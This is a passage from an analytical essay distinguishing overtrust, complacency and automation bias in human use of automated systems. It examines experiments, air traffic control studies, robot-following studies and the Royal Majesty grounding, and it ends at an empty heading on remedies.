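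An unexamined default can therefore be an assumption if it guides what the person leaves to the system, and it need not be active in any other sense. A driver who expects a pedestrian camera to work as well at night as by day starts to overtrust it when it gets dark, without having done or decided anything. Aroyo and colleagues are right that overtrust involves an assumption, but the word "actively" adds nothing and wrongly suggests deliberation.

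Researchers can't easily tell an unexamined default from no expectation at all, because asking about an expectation can create one. A driver who has never thought about stopped cars may reply, "I suppose it brakes for them." Itoh's driver reported having expected the system to slow the car somewhat, but said so after the crash, so the report could have been either a memory or an explanation formed afterward. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking beforehand and accepting "I have never thought about it" as an answer.

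Complacency does not require a belief that the system is reliable, since a driver who knows that the map is out of date may still be too busy to read the signs. Weak automation bias does not require it either, since a person may accept a system's output unchecked simply because they are in a hurry. Strong automation bias does involve a belief about the system, namely that it is more credible than the person's own judgement.

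### Attention that goes elsewhere

The dispute over whether complacency is passive is mostly about which word to use for the same behavior. In the 1993 multitask experiment, participants missed many failures on the gauges while they were also tracking a target and managing fuel. When a participant looks at the target instead of the gauges, Parasuraman and Manzey call this active because the participant is attending to another task, while Yocco would call it passive because the participant is not checking the gauges.

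Yocco himself describes something close to reallocation. In his account, people verify an AI tool's output when they start using it. Once the tool has proved reliable over dozens or hundreds of uses, they skip the parts where they have never seen an error, which UXmatters calls a rational use of scarce attention. They stop evaluating the output altogether only later. On this account, people reach the "passive" state through a series of sensible choices about where to look.

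However, people can shift their attention without choosing to. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, users with a high workload often consciously decide to rely on automation that they know to be imperfect. A driver who misses the signs while watching a lorry that has just swerved has made no such decision. If "active" means deliberate, only some complacency is active.

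If people check too little because other tasks need their attention, removing some of those tasks should help. But attention can also drift away from work altogether, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* considers complacency as a possible link between failures of vigilance and mind wandering. A pilot who is thinking about dinner has not reallocated attention to a competing task, and a lighter workload might make the problem worse. In the 1993 experiment, participants with nothing else to do caught almost every failure, which favours Parasuraman and Manzey's reallocation explanation in that case. The result does not show that every case of complacency has the same cause, so reallocation is better treated as one explanation of complacency than as part of its definition.

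Weak automation bias can arise in the same way, when someone accepts an automated diagnosis because another task leaves no time to verify it. In strong automation bias, the person has paid attention to the contrary evidence, so the error cannot be that they were looking elsewhere.

### Acts and omissions

The same failure can be called passive or active, depending on which part of the person's behaviour is considered. Yocco's example of complacency is a software engineer who accepts a security fix from an AI that has been correct 99 per cent of the time, and does not notice that the fix will slow the program down. Yocco would call the failure passive because the engineer skipped a check. But the harm came from clicking "Accept", which is an action.

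Commission errors often combine an act with a missing check. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) attributes them to people who defer to a system they perceive as infallible and fail to compare its results with the available information. In Yocco's account of automation bias, by contrast, the user has made the comparison and found a discrepancy.

For the same reason, the pairing that Wickens and colleagues use is more useful for designing experiments than for defining the terms. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists commission errors and delayed responses, as well as omission errors, among the possible results of complacency. Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term both to acting on incorrect advice and to overlooking problems that a system has not flagged. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical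 safety*, clinicians with automation bias accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, and the effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. In a screening clinic, the bias would therefore be strongest where it leads to inaction.

Yocco's contrast between not checking and deferring after a check is real, but it corresponds to the difference between weak and strong automation bias. It does not correspond to the difference between omission and commission errors. In breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas of an X-ray image, all four combinations are possible:

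| | Omission error: the clinician does not recall a woman who needs tests | Commission error: the clinician recalls a woman who does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak bias** | Does not examine an area because it has no mark | Sees a mark and orders tests without examining the area |
| **Strong bias** | Notices a suspicious area, but dismisses it because it has no mark | Examines a marked area and finds it harmless, but orders tests because of the mark |

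The clinician who dismisses the suspicious area is active in Yocco's terms, having found a discrepancy and deferred to the machine. The result is still an omission, because the woman goes home without further tests. The clinician who orders tests without examining the marked area has acted, but never found a discrepancy. In both cases, whether automation bias counts as "active" depends on which sense is meant.

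Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, say that automation bias can lead to errors when people favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". The word "even" allows for people who never encounter such information. A reader who overlooks it will think that automation bias occurs only when people favour the output despite contradictory information.

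The act sense does not apply to overtrust, because a driver may overtrust the brakes while doing nothing, while steering, or before getting into the car.

### Controlling and monitoring

Automation often turns a person who did a job into one who watches a machine do it, and some authors attribute complacency to this change. Visual Expert, a human factors website, says in discussing a self-driving car collision that complacency occurs when someone "passively monitors" a highly reliable system for a length of time. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) extends the idea to people who used to type documents and now review AI-generated text, and describes the decline in vigilance as inherent to the shift from active to passive work.

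The best evidence that the role matters comes from air traffic control. In the 1990s, American planners proposed "free flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only when aircraft were in danger of coming too close. Several research groups used simulations to study how this would affect controllers.

*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarises a 2001 experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman compared the two roles. Controllers worked with similar traffic in both. When in control, they detected potential conflicts and gave aircraft instructions to resolve them, and when monitoring, they only clicked a button to report each conflict. They detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance when in control and 197 seconds when monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic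 but caused no delay in moderate traffic.

Controllers missed 65 per cent of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 per cent in moderate traffic, and monitoring did not significantly increase either figure. Being in control helped them detect conflicts sooner, which leaves more time to prevent a collision, but there is no good evidence that it helped them detect more conflicts.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, measured awareness by how quickly controllers answered questions about the traffic. Controllers answered more slowly when monitoring than when in control, and heavy traffic made their awareness much worse only when they were monitoring. But they reported that their awareness was the same in both roles.

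The controllers' eye movements are relevant to complacency. The number and duration of their glances did not change between the roles, although the order in which they looked at things did. Willems and Truitt thought the experiment might have been too short to alter well-practised habits. Still, the controllers became less aware of the traffic with no sign that they were looking at it less, so a monitoring role can evidently do harm without making people check less often.

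Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, gave ten controllers traffic in which aircraft had increasing freedom. When pilots could change course without announcing it, controllers knew less about the traffic and rated their workload higher. Seven operational errors occurred in this condition and six in the other three combined, too few to support a conclusion. The study is weaker evidence about the role itself because the traffic also became less predictable, which the researchers thought probably explained the results.

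Later evidence is mixed. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, hid all the traffic from eight retired controllers until a computer detected a conflict, which the controllers then had to resolve. The controllers took about a second longer to answer questions about the traffic than when they detected conflicts themselves, but were about as accurate. In hour-long sessions, they resolved conflicts in 45 seconds on average, compared with 68 seconds when they also did the detecting, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. An earlier analysis that included shorter sessions had suggested the opposite. The controllers kept their authority over the aircraft throughout, so the experiment tests the value of taking part in detection, not of being in control.

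In the three free flight experiments, controllers watched aircraft that pilots were flying. They had no automated conflict detector to overtrust, monitor too little or follow against the evidence. The experiments' results may well apply to people who supervise machines too, but that would need a separate test.

The role sense also does not distinguish the three failures from one another, or from good performance. In the 1993 experiment, participants supervised the gauges whether or not they had other tasks, so the monitoring role alone cannot explain the failures they missed. They missed most of these failures while also controlling another process by hand. Pilots who shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist were controlling the aircraft at the time.

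### Which distinctions to keep

In the belief sense, overtrust differs from complacency because it requires a mistaken view of what the system can do, which complacency does not. It differs less clearly from strong automation bias, since both involve a view of the system's credibility, but a person can overtrust a system before it has given them anything to follow.

The act sense distinguishes two kinds of error, but complacency and automation bias can each lead to both. The attention sense describes one way of becoming complacent, and the role sense describes a job that someone else has usually assigned. An employer who reads that complacency is passive might tell operators to be more alert when they are already busy with other tasks the employer gave them. It is clearer to leave out "active" and "passive" and say what the person believed, checked and did.

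## Does overtrust cause complacency and automation bias?

People who skip a check may think the system is better than it is, or they may be busy, tired or unwilling to make the effort. If overtrust is usually the reason, teaching people what a system cannot do should make them check it more; otherwise, it could correct their beliefs without changing their behaviour.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", and propose a model of how both develop.

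### The integrated model

The model begins with complacency potential, a tendency to give a particular system less attention than it needs. For a pharmacist whose software checks each prescription for dangerous drug combinations, the tendency is stronger if the software has been reliable and consistent. It also depends on the pharmacist's general attitude to technology. Because it is only a tendency, a pharmacist who has it may still read every prescription on a quiet afternoon.

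On a busy afternoon, overtrust begins to affect the pharmacist's attention. The size of the effect depends on the workload, competing tasks and the pharmacist's state, such as tiredness. The pharmacist may stop comparing the drugs, or may keep reading the labels without taking them in, as some students did with the readings in Manzey's spacecraft simulation.

The pharmacist then loses situation awareness and no longer knows whether the drugs on the counter are safe together. This leads to an error only if the software fails, which is unusual. The pharmacist may then hand over a dangerous combination that the software missed (an omission error) or withhold a safe one because of a false warning (a commission error).

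Two feedback loops lead back to complacency potential. The first operates while the software works. Each time the pharmacist pays little attention and nothing goes wrong, complacency potential grows. With good software this can continue for a long time. If the software makes a mistake on one prescription in 200, about 78 per cent of pharmacists will encounter no mistake in their first 50 prescriptions.

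In the second loop, a failure weakens the tendency, but only if the pharmacist finds out about the failure. A patient who falls ill at home may never come back to complain, so the pharmacists who check least are the least likely to learn that they should check more.

Overtrust fits into the first loop, since a pharmacist may take a run of good results as proof that the software never fails. But the loop could also work without that belief. Skipping a check saves time, no harm follows, and the pharmacist skips the next one out of habit. In their abstract, Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role and do not mention overtrust. Several influences they identify, such as workload and time pressure, have no obvious connection to what a person believes about the system.

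### High expectations

Overtrust can explain complacency and automation bias only if people trust automation too much, and there is some evidence that they expect a great deal of it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task. Most expected the aid to do much better, according to Jovchevski and colleagues.

They also describe a finding from Dzindolet's group that explaining why an aid might make mistakes raised people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. The extra trust could be justified if the explanation helped people recognise when the aid was likely to be wrong, but not if it only made the mistakes seem excusable.

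Machines often outperform humans, so expecting them to is not itself overtrust. High expectations also don't always lead to reliance. In the earlier detection experiments by the same group, most participants who had learned that the detector was far better still chose to be paid for their own decisions. Perhaps they had expected near perfection and were disappointed, but their high initial expectations did not determine their final choice.

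### Saving effort

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) explain automation bias mainly by the limits of human attention and thinking. On this view, people are "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort when they can, and following an automated aid is an easy way to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the cognitive-heuristic account and contrast it with the overtrust account.

Skitka and her co-authors found that people who believed computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but they considered the relationship fairly weak. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer's advice when other information contradicted it. They attributed the difference to effort, because all the information in the earlier work was easy to get and people could consult it without much vigilance. They argued that effort and vigilance matter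 much more than beliefs about computers when information is harder to get.

The 2000 study also found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability gives people a reason to work harder but no new information about how good the aid is. This favours the effort account, although people who are accountable might also think more carefully about whether to trust the aid.

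The two accounts are compatible. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice one time in ten, and a person loses 100 points for following wrong advice and 8 points for checking. Checking prevents an average loss of 10 points, so it is worth doing every time. Consider four people who check only if the loss they expect from not checking is greater than the burden they feel from checking.

| Person | Believed chance of wrong advice | Loss they count | Expected loss | Felt cost of checking | Do they check? |
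|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E overtrusts the aid a lot | 5% | 100 | 5 | 8 | No |
| F overtrusts it slightly | 9% | 100 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| G knows the error rate, but someone else bears half the loss | 10% | 50 | 5 | 8 | No |
| H knows the error rate, but finds checking tedious | 10% | 100 | 10 | 12 | No |

E, G and H all fail to make a check they should make, but only E fails because of overtrust. Explaining the aid's error rate would help E but not G or H. Making people accountable would help G, who would then bear more of the loss. F overtrusts the aid but still checks it, because the overtrust is too small to change that decision.

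People seldom do these calculations, and a distracted person may not decide anything. But the example shows why evidence about a whole group can mislead. Among these four, the correlation between trust and checking is only about −0.14, even though overtrust fully explains E's behaviour. A correlation of −1 would mean that checking falls in a perfectly straight line as trust rises, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relation.

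### Do people who trust more check less?

In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure complacency potential, with questions about everyday automation such as cash machines and cruise control. Among people with high scores, those who scored higher monitored an automated system less well, with a correlation of −0.42. The relationship did not hold for the rest of the sample, so it may be a chance result. The questionnaire also measures attitudes to automation in general, and a high score may reflect justified trust in reliable machines rather than overtrust.

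Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no link between how much people said they trusted a system and how they monitored it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who trusted a system more monitored it less well, but only in the pooled data.

Pooling groups makes a sample larger, which can reveal a weak relationship, but it can also create one that has nothing to do with overtrust. Suppose one group uses a system that is right 60 per cent of the time and expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time. A second group's system is right 90 per cent of the time, and they expect 85 per cent. The second group trusts more and will probably check less, so the pooled data will show that trust goes with less checking. But the first group is the one that overtrusts its system, and it checks more than the second, which slightly underestimates its own.

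Comparing people who all use the same system avoids this problem, because the system's capability is the same for everyone and whoever trusts it more is further towards overtrust. But a correlation between trust and checking would not show that anyone overtrusted the system. Everyone in the group might trust it too little, with those who trust it least checking it most.

Lee and See concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. To estimate how strong the connection is, Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 published correlations between people's ratings of trust and their dependence on automation, meaning how often they used it or agreed with it. The correlations averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with the highest coming from just six people. If the scores are roughly normally distributed,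 an average of 0.15 means that the more trusting of two randomly chosen people will also depend more on the automation about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise report a low average correlation. They also reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

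These figures may understate the effect of trust, because whether people use automation also depends on how good they think they are at the task. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their self-confidence. Two people who trust an aid equally may therefore behave differently because one doubts their own ability, and measuring only trust would not explain the difference.

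People can also depend on automation while still checking it. A pharmacist who reads every prescription and agrees with the software each time depends on it heavily by this measure, but is not complacent. Correlations between trust and monitoring are more relevant to complacency, and Patton found far fewer of them. They averaged −0.14, or −0.31 without one study in which participants could look up additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. Patton excluded it from the second average because looking something up takes more effort than glancing at a display.

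The −0.31 deserves little weight because it averages only three correlations from two studies. One study had 35 participants and contributed two of the correlations, and the other had six participants. In the excluded study of 45 people, those who trusted more looked up more information, with a correlation of 0.35. That study is arguably the most relevant to automation bias, since verifying a diagnosis usually means looking something up rather than glancing at a screen.

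Eye-tracking research gives somewhat better support to the idea that people look less at systems they trust. Sato, Inman and colleagues combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (2023) and found that people looked less often at an automated monitoring task when they trusted the automation's performance more. Trust in how the automation worked, or in the intentions behind it, had no such relationship. This makes sense if people look less because they have seen the automation do well.

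Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 participants track a target while monitoring a second task with the help of a signalling system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Over three sessions, participants came to trust the system's performance more and looked at the monitoring task less. This happened whether the researchers presented the system as automation or as autonomy, meaning a system that works without human input.

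Two things can change over the same period without one causing the other. With practice, participants might have needed fewer glances to learn the same amount. Sato, Chancey and Yamani also suggest that repeated exposure helps people calibrate their trust to the system's actual capability. If so, participants looked less because their trust had become more accurate, not because they overtrusted the system.

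### Which way does the influence run?

Checking less can increase trust, because people who don't look for failures find fewer of them. According to Patton, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation also leads people to trust it, since they want to trust what they depend on. Either process would produce a correlation between trust and reliance even if trust had no effect on behaviour.

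Experiments that change people's beliefs but not the system can rule this out. Patton cites one by Bowden and colleagues (2021), who varied how reliable people thought the automation was, but not how reliable it was. Trust and dependence both rose with perceived reliability. This is good evidence that beliefs about a system affect how people use it, and that an exaggerated belief could therefore lead to overreliance. It doesn't show whether people also checked less.

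Several other studies in Patton's review found that more reliable automation led people to depend on it more, and that increased trust statistically mediated at least part of this effect. But mediation analysis can mislead if the researchers haven't measured something else that affects both trust and dependence. For example, users of a reliable aid may learn that their checks never find anything, which could make them both trust it more and check it less.

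Experiments on workload provide the clearest evidence that people can check automation less without trusting it more. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang, which Patton describes, participants looked at the automated task less as their other work became harder, but their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust fell.

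Participants may still have trusted the automation too much throughout, and started to neglect it only once they were busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for this, because complacency potential affects attention only under certain conditions. But then overtrust would be a background condition, and the extra work would explain why participants looked less than before. The experiments also don't establish that participants looked less than they should have, since a busier person may have good reason to look at each task less often.

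### Following a robot without trusting it

Experiments with robots can separate belief from action more directly, by making a robot visibly unreliable and testing whether people still do what it asks. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home robot that worked either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as to pour orange juice on a pot plant.

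The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but, according to Salem and Dautenhahn's (2015) summary of the results, did not affect how far people cooperated. Cooperation did depend on what the robot asked for, particularly whether the result could be undone, so people were evidently thinking about the consequences of the requests.

If trust strongly determined compliance, lowering trust should have reduced compliance. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that trust had no effect, and people in an experiment may do odd things because they assume the researchers want them to. The participants could have kept trusting the researchers even as their trust in the robot fell.

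A year later, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot when their safety seemed to depend on it. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

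While each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, not the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it perform badly.

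The other 16 took part in smaller exploratory studies with more obvious failures. In some, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot directed participants during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still followed its directions. R&D World reported that participants began to question the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency.

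The paper's title calls this overtrust, and participants' explanations partly support that. In a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard report that most participants said they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. Participants who believed this even though the robot had just gone into the wrong room probably did overtrust it.

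However, they gave these reasons after following the robot, and may have been trying to justify what they had done. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often treat compliance as a measure of trust, and that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. That agreement is weak evidence of trust if people would say the same about a request they had followed without thinking.

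Participants also had reasons to follow the robot that did not require much trust in it. It was pointing to a real exit, and the corridor they had come through was full of smoke. Someone who doubted the robot could reasonably have gone where it pointed, just as they might have followed an arrow on the wall. Without a comparison group who saw only an arrow, we cannot tell how much the robot itself mattered. The researchers suggested that it may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure, which would explain why people obeyed it whether or not they thought highly of its abilities.

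The main experiment therefore shows that people complied with a robot they had reason to doubt, but not that they overtrusted it. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because an arrow pointing into a room blocked by furniture would probably have made most people look elsewhere. But that was a small exploratory study, and only some participants went along with the robot. It would have helped to ask participants, just before the alarm, how much they trusted the robot. If those who had seen it fail reported low trust and still followed it, high trust could not explain their compliance.

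The same column describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70 per cent of the time, and individuals did so about 80 per cent of the time when it carried food. Fifteen participants suspected the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Wagner and his co-authors present this as overtrust, but these participants had noticed a danger that an overtrusting person would be expected to miss. They may have thought a bomb extremely unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse.

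### A cause among others

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Parasuraman and Manzey's wording suggests. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a system too much, as Bowden's experiment indicates, and it probably leads some to check too little. But people can also check too little because they are busy or checking is tedious, and they can follow a system without thinking highly of it.

When overtrust causes complacency or automation bias, it differs from them as a cause differs from its effect. The pharmacist first overestimates the software and later leaves prescriptions unread. When the link is weak, overtrust can occur without the other two failures, and they can occur without it. Both relations can hold, even for the same person at different times, so the case for treating overtrust as a separate failure does not depend on how often it causes the other two.

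Overtrust is probably linked more strongly to some errors than to others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, but commission errors to a combination of neglecting information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior. Strong automation bias seems the most likely to involve overtrust. By definition, the person has already attended to the contrary evidence, so the bias cannot be explained by a wish to save the effort of looking for it. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore base their analysis of strong bias on the overtrust account.

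Defining complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust would make it impossible to test whether overtrust causes them. It would also make complacency harder to identify. To find out whether a busy pharmacist was complacent, an employer would have to learn what the pharmacist thought of the software, as well as whether the pharmacist was reading the prescriptions.

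## Telling the three apart in particular cases

Someone who doesn't check an automated system may trust it too much, may be neglecting a check they know they should make, or may be right not to check. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the system fails, how often the person thinks it fails, and what a check is worth.

### Five operators

Suppose an operator loses 1 point by checking a system's output and 100 points by missing a failure, and that a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the loss. If the system fails in a proportion p of uses, an operator who doesn't check loses 100p points on average, so checking is better when p is above 1 per cent.

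| Operator | True failure rate | Rate the operator believes | Average loss without a check | What the operator does | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | Does not check | No fault |
| B | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | Does not check | Overtrust, and complacency as a result |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5 | Does not check | Complacency without overtrust |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5 | Checks, sees contrary evidence, follows the system anyway | Strong automation bias |
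| E | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.5 | Does not check | Overtrust that changes nothing |

Suppose A's system fails about once in a thousand uses. Missing that failure would lose A 100 points, while checking every use would lose 1,000. A does better by not checking every time, but will eventually miss a failure. An investigator who knows only about that failure may call A complacent, which is the mistake Moray and Inagaki warned against.

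B and C each lose 5 points per use by not checking, when they would lose only 1 by checking. B's behaviour makes sense given what B believes, so learning the true failure rate should be enough to make B check. C already knows the rate but may be tired, bored or busy. If C would lose more than 5 points by looking away from other urgent tasks to check, C is not complacent.

B and E both underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 50, but only B's mistake affects the decision to check. E's mistake would also matter if the penalty for a missed failure rose to 1,000 points. Checking would then be worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.1 per cent, but E would see no reason to check.

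D is right about how often the system fails but misjudges a single case. Suppose D's check also gives a false sign of failure in 1 per cent of the cases where the system is right. In a thousand uses, D will see contrary evidence about 60 times, and the system will be wrong in 50 of those cases. If D still thinks the system is probably right when the check contradicts it, D overtrusts the system in that kind of situation, even though D's overall trust is well calibrated. Strong automation bias and overtrust therefore overlap in this case.

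Most signs that A's system had failed would be false, as with any alarm for a rare condition. Someone who saw contrary evidence and still thought the system was probably right would usually be correct. A second look would be worthwhile, but the belief would not be biased. Following the system therefore counts as a mistake only when the contrary evidence is strong enough, given the system's record.

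Complacency overlaps with weak automation bias. An operator who follows a system's recommendation without looking at the other available information shows both. But an operator can be complacent without showing automation bias. For example, a pilot who neglects the instruments for most of a flight may still check them carefully before changing course.

### What to measure

A, B, C and E all do the same thing, so an observer would need more information to tell them apart, including a separate comparison for each diagnosis.

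| Diagnosis | What to compare | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | The failure rate a person expects and the actual rate, for the same function and conditions | Asking only after the person knows how things turned out |
| Complacency | The checks a person makes and the checks the situation requires | Counting a look at information that comes from the system itself |
| Automation bias | Decisions made with wrong advice and decisions on the same cases without it | Counting errors that people would have made anyway |

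To separate weak from strong automation bias, researchers also need to know whether the person took in the contrary evidence.

In Skitka's study of students with a joystick, a map and gauges, described earlier, the students on average trusted the aid too little and still showed automation bias. The aid was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving directives. Afterwards, the students estimated its reliability at about 81 per cent for announcements and 82 per cent for directives, so they thought it failed about three times as often as it did. Yet they had followed 65 per cent of its wrong directives.

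An average can hide a few students who overtrusted the aid. Beliefs about the aid did seem to matter, since students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44). Skitka's text states the reverse, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this seems to misread a scale on which higher numbers meant more failures. The correlation does not show which way the influence ran, because students gave their estimates at the end, and those who had caught the aid's mistakes would naturally report more of them.

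### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Accident investigators have to tell the three apart without an experimenter's records. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, in 1997.

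Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and does not correct for wind or current. The autopilot's software did not detect the switch, and the autopilot steered by the estimated positions for about 34 hours while wind and sea pushed the ship west.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, using coordinates from the GPS receiver. This looks like diligent checking, but the chart was bound to agree with the receiver. The receiver's small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant the receiver had no valid satellite position. The officers knew what these symbols meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

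The ship also had Loran-C, an independent system that used radio signals from land. The second officer said he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found their positions about a mile apart. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

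Complacency, in the sense of too little checking, is the best-supported diagnosis. Good seamanship requires more than one source of position information, and the officers did not meet that standard. The standard is also easy to justify financially. Suppose that comparing the two systems before approaching land takes $5 worth of an officer's time and would prevent a $7 million loss if there were a hidden error. The check is then worth making unless the chance of such an error is below one in 1.4 million, so even an officer with a very high opinion of GPS could have good reason to check it.

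The chief officer's handling of a buoy also fits weak automation bias, since he let the system's output stand in for an independent identification. Early that evening, he saw a target on the radar and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, because it appeared when and where the GPS position had led him to expect one. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he later explained that the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary.

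The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the ship's master that he had. He said afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. If that is true, he noticed evidence against the GPS position and explained it away, which would be a strong case of automation bias. But his account may be unreliable, because he had already misled the master and had an obvious motive to blame the equipment.

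Lookouts also reported a yellow light, several high red lights and, shortly before the grounding, blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. The record does not show whether he realised that the lights should not have been there. If he did not, he failed to take in the evidence, like the students in Manzey's experiment who opened the right readings but missed what they showed.

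The evidence of overtrust is weaker. The NTSB named "overreliance" in its finding of probable cause, but that term describes what the officers did. The NTSB was more tentative about what they believed, writing only that their testimony "suggested" they thought GPS superior to the other instruments, and that they "may have believed" its years of reliable service made a second source unnecessary.

The officers knew that GPS could fail, because they had seen the signal degrade and the ship's position jump about on the radar map. This usually set off a loud alarm, and the NTSB thought that the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of monitoring the receiver. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same speed and heading data, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The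 officers probably did not know about this limitation. If they overtrusted anything, it was most likely the alarm, and asking them how much they trusted GPS might not have revealed this.

Some of what went wrong can be explained without reference to trust. The ship's depth alarm should have been set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still set to zero, as it would be in port. At the usual setting it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning. Someone may have forgotten to change it. The GPS receiver was in a chart room behind the main console, and its only audible warning was a one-second series of chirps. The installer had not connected it to an external alarm.

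### Deference without trust

The ship's officers seem to have thought well of their equipment. Other people follow systems they doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which many judges and lawyers doubted software for predicting reoffending but used it to reduce their own risks.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is safe to release, but the software gives a high risk score. If the judge detains the defendant and the score is wrong, the defendant loses their freedom, but nobody can prove the mistake because the defendant was never released. If the judge releases the defendant and the defendant commits a crime, people will ask why the judge ignored the score. So even a judge who knows exactly how often the score is wrong can have a selfish reason to follow it.

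This is overreliance, because the judge gives the score more weight than its accuracy warrants. It is not overtrust, and if the judge has read the whole file, it is not complacency either. In an experiment it would look like strong automation bias, because the judge reached one conclusion and then switched to the system's, but this judge does not think the system is more credible.

Doctors can be in the same position. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and some software uses a patient's record to score the risk of misuse or overdose. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient's score is high only because several specialists treated her cancer. The doctor might still refuse her a painkiller, for fear that a regulator will ask about the score. The patient suffers from the refusal, while the doctor would face many of the consequences if a prescription went wrong.

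Researchers could test whether people follow a score out of fear of blame by having them decide similar cases with and without a record that others can inspect. If people follow the score only when there is a record, the cause is probably fear of blame. If they also follow it when there is no record, they may believe the score or be saving themselves effort.

People can also defer to a system they mistrust for reasons other than fear of blame. Alberdi and colleagues studied breast screening, where clinicians were influenced by software they said they mistrusted. They suggest that simply having a tool available may reduce a person's sense of responsibility, much as people make less effort when they work in a group. They also found evidence that clinicians relied on the software when a cancer was hard to detect and they had no better source of information.

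Alberdi and colleagues also suggest an explanation that involves no failure of attention or trust. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women for further tests. If the software's marks lead to extra recalls, a clinician may compensate by requiring stronger signs before recalling a woman whose image has no marks. The clinician will then miss some cancers that they would have caught without the software, even if they miss fewer in total. Alberdi and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to a sensitive tool. The software has caused those errors, but as with operator A, they do not show that the person used the system badly.

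### Matching the remedy to the cause

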